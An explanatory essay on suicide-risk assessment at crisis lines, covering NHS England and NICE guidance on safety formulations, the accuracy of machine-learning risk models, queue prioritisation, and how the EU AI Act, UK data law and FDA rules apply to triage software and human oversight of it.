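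Some questions in crisis services' scripts would also not meet the guidance. NHS England advises against asking "Can you keep yourself safe?", because the answer reveals little and the question makes the person responsible for the outcome. Supportiv's moderators ask a similar question, whether a user can commit to staying safe for 24 hours. NHS England prefers an open question about what is on the person's mind. Practitioners can still ask directly about thoughts, intent and plans, but only as part of a broader conversation, and they should not assume that a denial is true. A "denied" entry on a dashboard should therefore not count as proof that an indicator is absent.

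### What a safety formulation contains

NHS England asks for a safety formulation instead of a risk level. In a safety formulation, the practitioner and the person at risk work out together what makes the person less safe and what makes them safer. This leads to a plan. NICE asks mental health professionals for something similar, called a "risk formulation".

A safety formulation has at least three parts. NHS England illustrates them with a man called Jamil, and the last column shows how they apply to the student in the first section.

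| Part | Jamil | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting problem: the current difficulty in staying safe | Attempted suicide after his business failed and has not ruled out trying again | Is thinking of killing herself, with a plan and pills at home |
| Precipitating factors: what raises the danger | Alcohol, migraines and feeling like a burden | Exams, lack of sleep and being alone with the pills |
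| Protective factors: what lowers the danger | His brother, exercise and hopes for a new business | A flatmate who can take the pills and stay with her |

A fuller version adds long-standing factors, such as past trauma, and current ones that keep the problem going, such as an addiction.

The safety plan follows from these details. Jamil's might list a migraine as a warning sign, exercise as the first thing to try, his brother as the person to ring, someone else in case his brother doesn't answer, and the number of a crisis line. The student's first step is to give her pills to her flatmate. Both of them could be "high risk", but the next counsellor couldn't tell from that label which of these things to do.

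A dashboard could support this work if it showed the facts staff had established and the questions still open. It could not write the formulation alone, because the person at risk has to agree that it is right. Crisis counsellors would usually have to write a short one, since the average chat at Sahar lasts 37 minutes and the person is often anonymous.

The evidence for formulation is weaker than the firm wording of the guidance suggests. NHS England bases its approach partly on an opinion piece, *Assessment of suicide risk in mental health practice*, in which Hawton, Lascelles and colleagues (2022) argue that a preoccupation with prediction can harm patients and clinicians. NICE found that a full assessment by mental health specialists reduced repeated self-harm over 12 months. Formulation is only one part of that assessment, so the finding does not show its separate effect.

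### Machine learning and long-term prediction

Developers of newer models often argue that machine learning has overcome the weaknesses of the old questionnaires. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, which combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Two of the researchers, Keith Hawton and Nav Kapur, also did work that NHS England based its guidance on.

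The average results were:

| Outcome | Study design | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | Cohort | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | Case-control | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Either | Cohort | 46% | 93% | 9% |

A cohort study follows a whole group of people, most of whom never harm themselves. A case-control study compares people who have harmed themselves with people who have not, often in equal numbers. Spittal and colleagues warn that case-control studies make models look more accurate than they are, which may explain why sensitivity was 82% in those studies but 46% in cohort studies.

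If 70 of 10,000 patients die by suicide within a year, the figures for suicide mean that a typical model would flag about 32 of the 70 and miss about 38. It would also flag about 497 people who do not die by suicide, so about one flag in 17 would be correct.

A larger share of flags is correct where the outcome is more common. Spittal and colleagues calculated this share for a model that is ten times as likely to flag someone who goes on to have the outcome as someone who does not, which is slightly better than the averages they found. In the general population, 0.1% of its flags for suicide within a year would be correct. Among people who had just left hospital after self-harm, 17% of its flags for suicide and 66% of its flags for further self-harm would be correct. These shares would be lower for the next few days or weeks, the period services usually need to forecast, because fewer people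 harm themselves in that time than in a year.

The study appears to make a mistake in its figures for people without a flag. It reports that only 90% of unflagged people in the case-control studies of self-harm avoided the outcome. But it assumes that 2.1% of all patients harm themselves, so 97.9% would avoid it even if nobody used a model. The mistake does not affect the figures in the table.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for choosing who gets an intervention, and are no better than the old scales. They judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias. In one of the 53, Wilimitis and colleagues evaluated Vanderbilt's model and found a sensitivity of 59% but a positive predictive value of only 5%.

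Other researchers think the case against prediction is overstated. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, criticise NICE for drawing strong conclusions from a review that included very little evidence. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) identifies five models that performed well in external validation, which tests a model on people whose data the developers did not use to build it. It also finds too many models that nobody has validated. Five models can perform well even if the average model performs poorly. Because suicide is rare, a model can also rank people well by risk even if most of its flags are wrong.

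The review by Spittal and colleagues mainly concerns long-term prediction, not ordering a queue or judging danger during a chat. Most of the models used health records, insurance claims or official registers, and their forecasts covered 30 days to more than a year. The researchers excluded studies that relied on self-reported attempts or whose only outcome was suicidal thoughts. The results are strong evidence against using a model to decide who should get follow-up care after a call, but they do not show how well software can recognise a message from someone who has just taken an overdose.

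### False reassurance, rationing and the queue

Critics of risk levels fear that a low rating reassures staff who should still be asking questions. One parent quoted by NHS England described an assessment of three crude checklist questions that put their son at low risk the day before he took his own life. Critics also object to services using levels to decide who gets help at all. People who score just below the threshold then get nothing, although many would have benefited.

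Defenders of prediction reply that services cannot give everyone intensive help. In a simulation discussed by Spittal and colleagues, a programme of contact and follow-up could be worth its cost if the test used to select people had a sensitivity of at least 17% and a specificity of 95%. For cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, the minimum sensitivity was 36%. In the cohort studies, the average model for suicide and the average model for hospital-treated self-harm meet both standards. A health service that wants the most benefit for its money could therefore use a model that misses more than half of future cases.

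Spittal and colleagues answer that those missed people could have benefited too. They would offer every patient treated for self-harm an assessment of their needs and proven aftercare. That is the better policy if the service has the resources. Several effective interventions, such as safety planning and brief follow-up contact, do not require a risk level. But a service with places for only a tenth of its patients still has to choose who gets one.

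The choice is milder in a waiting queue, because everyone who stays is eventually answered. Suppose 20 people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free every three minutes, starting now. One of them has taken an overdose and is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue. Software moves flagged people to the front and keeps everyone else in order of arrival.

| How the service orders the queue | Her average wait | Her average wait if the software misses her |
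|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 28.5 minutes | – |
| Software with 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity | about 17 minutes | about 30 minutes |
| Software with 90% sensitivity and 10% false alarms | about 6 minutes | about 31 minutes |

Even the weaker software shortens her average wait considerably, and if it misses her, she waits only a minute or two longer than she would if people were answered in order of arrival. If a hospital used the same software to decide who got aftercare, a patient it missed would get none. This difference is the best argument for treating the queue differently from the uses that NICE rejects.

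The example leaves out new arrivals. On a busy night, flagged newcomers would keep moving ahead of her, and she might give up before anyone answered. A service could limit this harm by raising everyone's priority as they wait, so that people with low scores wait longer but can still reach someone.

NICE also tells primary care staff to prioritise referral to mental health professionals when the person's distress is high or rising, when suicidal intent is increasing, when the person asks for more support or when the staff member is worried. It limits its recommendation of aftercare within 48 hours to people with continuing safety concerns, partly because services lack the staff to see everyone that quickly. These priorities depend on what is happening now rather than on a forecast, so a queue that puts a reported overdose first follows the same reasoning, but one that ranks people by their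 estimated chance of suicide over the next year does not.

### Which services the guidance covers

NICE's guideline covers people who have harmed themselves for any reason. It is written for charities as well as health services, schools and prisons, but it is not mandatory. Texters who have thought about suicide but never harmed themselves fall outside its stated scope, although the arguments against prediction apply equally to them.

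NHS England's guidance applies to all mental health practitioners in England. NHS England expects every NHS-commissioned service to adopt the guidance's principles and "strongly" encourages private and charity practitioners to follow them. The professionals whom Shout provides in NHS regions therefore seem to be covered. It is less clear whether the guidance covers Shout's volunteers, who are not mental health practitioners, but the charity could choose to apply the principles to them. NHS England's online training is also open to charity practitioners, and the crisis charities Samaritans and PAPYRUS have endorsed the guidance.

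A crisis line in England could still order its queue, because NHS England's guidance does not discuss queues. It would find it harder to justify a screen like Open Up's, which labels each person low, medium, high or crisis. It could replace the label with a statement of the concern and the reason for it, such as "urgent now: says she has taken tablets". This would give the counsellor more information, and staff would be less likely to copy it into next week's record as a fixed fact about the person.

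### The EU AI Act and crisis lines

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. The term describes the software, not the person using the crisis line. Annex III of the Act lists uses that can make a system high-risk. Point 5(d) covers software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, software that dispatches or prioritises police, firefighters or medical help, and systems for emergency healthcare triage.

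The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret these categories, and its *Essential Services* page gives examples. One example, close to the systems in this field, is a triage chatbot that assesses the severity and urgency of chats with emergency mental health services. The Commission considers the chatbot high-risk because it directs the response and could misclassify someone.

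A system can still be high-risk when a person makes the decision. The Commission counts software that monitors waiting emergency calls and alerts a call-taker to a life-threatening one as high-risk, although the call-taker decides what to do. Software that helps a call-taker recognise an emergency during the call is also high-risk, which would cover a system like Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alerts. A tool that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out key words is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate or classify the calls.

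Whether a charity's chat line falls under point 5(d) depends first on whether it counts as an emergency service. The wording does not exclude charities. A suicide prevention line that accepts people in immediate danger and can call an ambulance for them looks much like the Commission's example. A charity that offers young people general emotional support and tells anyone in danger to ring the emergency number could argue that its chats are neither emergency calls nor patient triage.

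It then depends on what the software does. For a suicide prevention line in the EU, the likely answers are:

| Use of the software | Likely status under point 5(d) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot rates urgency before a counsellor joins | High-risk | Nearly identical to the Commission's example |
| Software moves urgent chats up the queue | High-risk | Similar to alerts about waiting emergency calls |
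| A counsellor sees a risk level during the chat | High-risk | Similar to live support for emergency call-takers |
| Software transcribes calls | Not high-risk | The Commission excludes transcription |
| Software drafts replies on request | Probably not high-risk | It suggests wording and does not rate the person |
| Software checks counsellors' work after calls | Probably not high-risk | It affects staff, though it could fall under a separate category for employment |

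The Act has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. It would not cover the first three uses, because it excludes profiling, and estimating a person's suicide risk from their messages is profiling.

These answers could change. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says that the Commission presented the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, that even the final version will not be binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The triage examples also apply only to software that makes no clinical assessment or diagnosis. Software that does might count as a medical device, which can make it high-risk by a different route.

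No service has to meet these duties yet. The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms that the EU's "Digital Omnibus" amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027. For medical devices and other regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

### What the Act requires of the people in charge

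Article 14 of the Act requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

A red flag with an override button would meet only part of this. To interpret the flag, a counsellor would also need to know what triggered it and roughly how often such flags are wrong, which they could not learn from Crisis Text Line's published figures.

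Article 26 sets out the duties of the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. A crisis line would have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It would also have to tell people in crisis that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. A charity that built its own model would have the developer's duties as well.

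The duty to monitor could be the hardest for a small service to meet, because the logs would not show whom the software had missed. Someone would still have to read a sample of unflagged chats.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of Annex III, but its data-protection law limits some automated decisions, under rules rewritten by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The rules apply to "significant" decisions, which have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. A decision counts as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in making it. To judge whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

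The reform made it easier for organisations to automate many decisions, as long as they tell people about the decisions, let them object and give them access to a person who can intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health information. A solely automated decision that uses such data generally needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a basis in law or a contract.

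Suppose a UK crisis line lets software order its queue, and a man who has taken an overdose waits 40 minutes because his message scored low. The delay could plausibly count as a serious effect. Nobody at the service had read his message when the software placed him, so no person was involved in deciding his place. The counsellor who eventually answers makes a different decision. To involve a person in ordering the queue, the service could have a supervisor read the waiting messages and move people up. If the supervisor only watches a list of scores, however, that involvement is hard to call meaningful.

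Asking for consent in the automatic first reply would be a weak solution. A person in crisis may agree without reading, and the service would need another way to handle anyone who refused.

Using a risk level during a chat is easier to defend because the counsellor has read the messages, can ask questions and decides what to do. The level is only one part of that decision. This would no longer be true if the service's rules required an ambulance for every "crisis" rating and the counsellor merely confirmed it.

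### Urgent decisions and the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Federal law exempts certain decision-support software for health professionals if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. In its guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA treats urgent decisions as a problem for this condition because a professional who must act immediately may not have time for that review.

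A live suicide-risk alert would have difficulty qualifying for the exemption because the decision can be urgent and a neural network's score has no simple basis to inspect. The exemption also may not cover software made for crisis counsellors, since many of them are volunteers, not health professionals.

Software that fails to qualify would still be a medical device only if it were intended for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. A crisis line could argue that ordering a queue is not a medical purpose, just as connecting patients to doctors does not make a switchboard a medical device. That argument would be harder to make for software that claims to detect suicidal intent and recommends a response, so it is uncertain how the FDA would treat the systems at US crisis lines.

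The condition in US law raises a practical difficulty for European services too. Staff have the least time to check the software when an error could lead to a death within minutes, which is also when human oversight is most valuable.

### Why an override button may not be enough

A supervisor who has to approve changes to a risk level needs time to read the conversation. Suppose one supervisor oversees 30 chats an hour and the software flags 12% of them, as in the first section's example. At six minutes a flag, the pace of the Allegheny supervisors, the reviews take about 22 minutes of each hour. If a surge quadruples the number of chats and no other supervisor helps, each hour's flags would take almost 90 minutes to review. The supervisor would still be able to change risk levels, but would have to approve most of them without reading the chat.

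To override a risk level, staff also need information that the software lacks or has misread. A counsellor can get it during a chat by asking questions. When a person's message is still unopened in the queue, an override depends on someone reading the messages the software ranked low. Even during a chat, a counsellor who sees only a score has nothing specific to disagree with. In the trials at Vanderbilt and in Copenhagen, staff often did not use alerts when they were easy to miss or hard to assess.

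Counsellors need the authority to change a risk level as much as they need the time. A volunteer who is allowed to lower a level may still expect blame if the person later dies. She can say she followed the system if she leaves a wrong red flag in place, but if she lowers it, the log contains her name and her reason. NHS England says clinicians feel a similar pressure to record risk levels because of managers' expectations or legal worries, and it calls the belief that levels reduce liability a myth.

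A service could reduce the pressure by reviewing accepted flags as strictly as overridden ones, asking volunteers why they agreed with the software as well as why they disagreed. It could also test its oversight by adding deliberate errors to practice chats and counting how many the counsellors correct. The number of overrides alone would be a poor measure of oversight, since a low number could mean that the software is usually right or that staff have stopped checking it.
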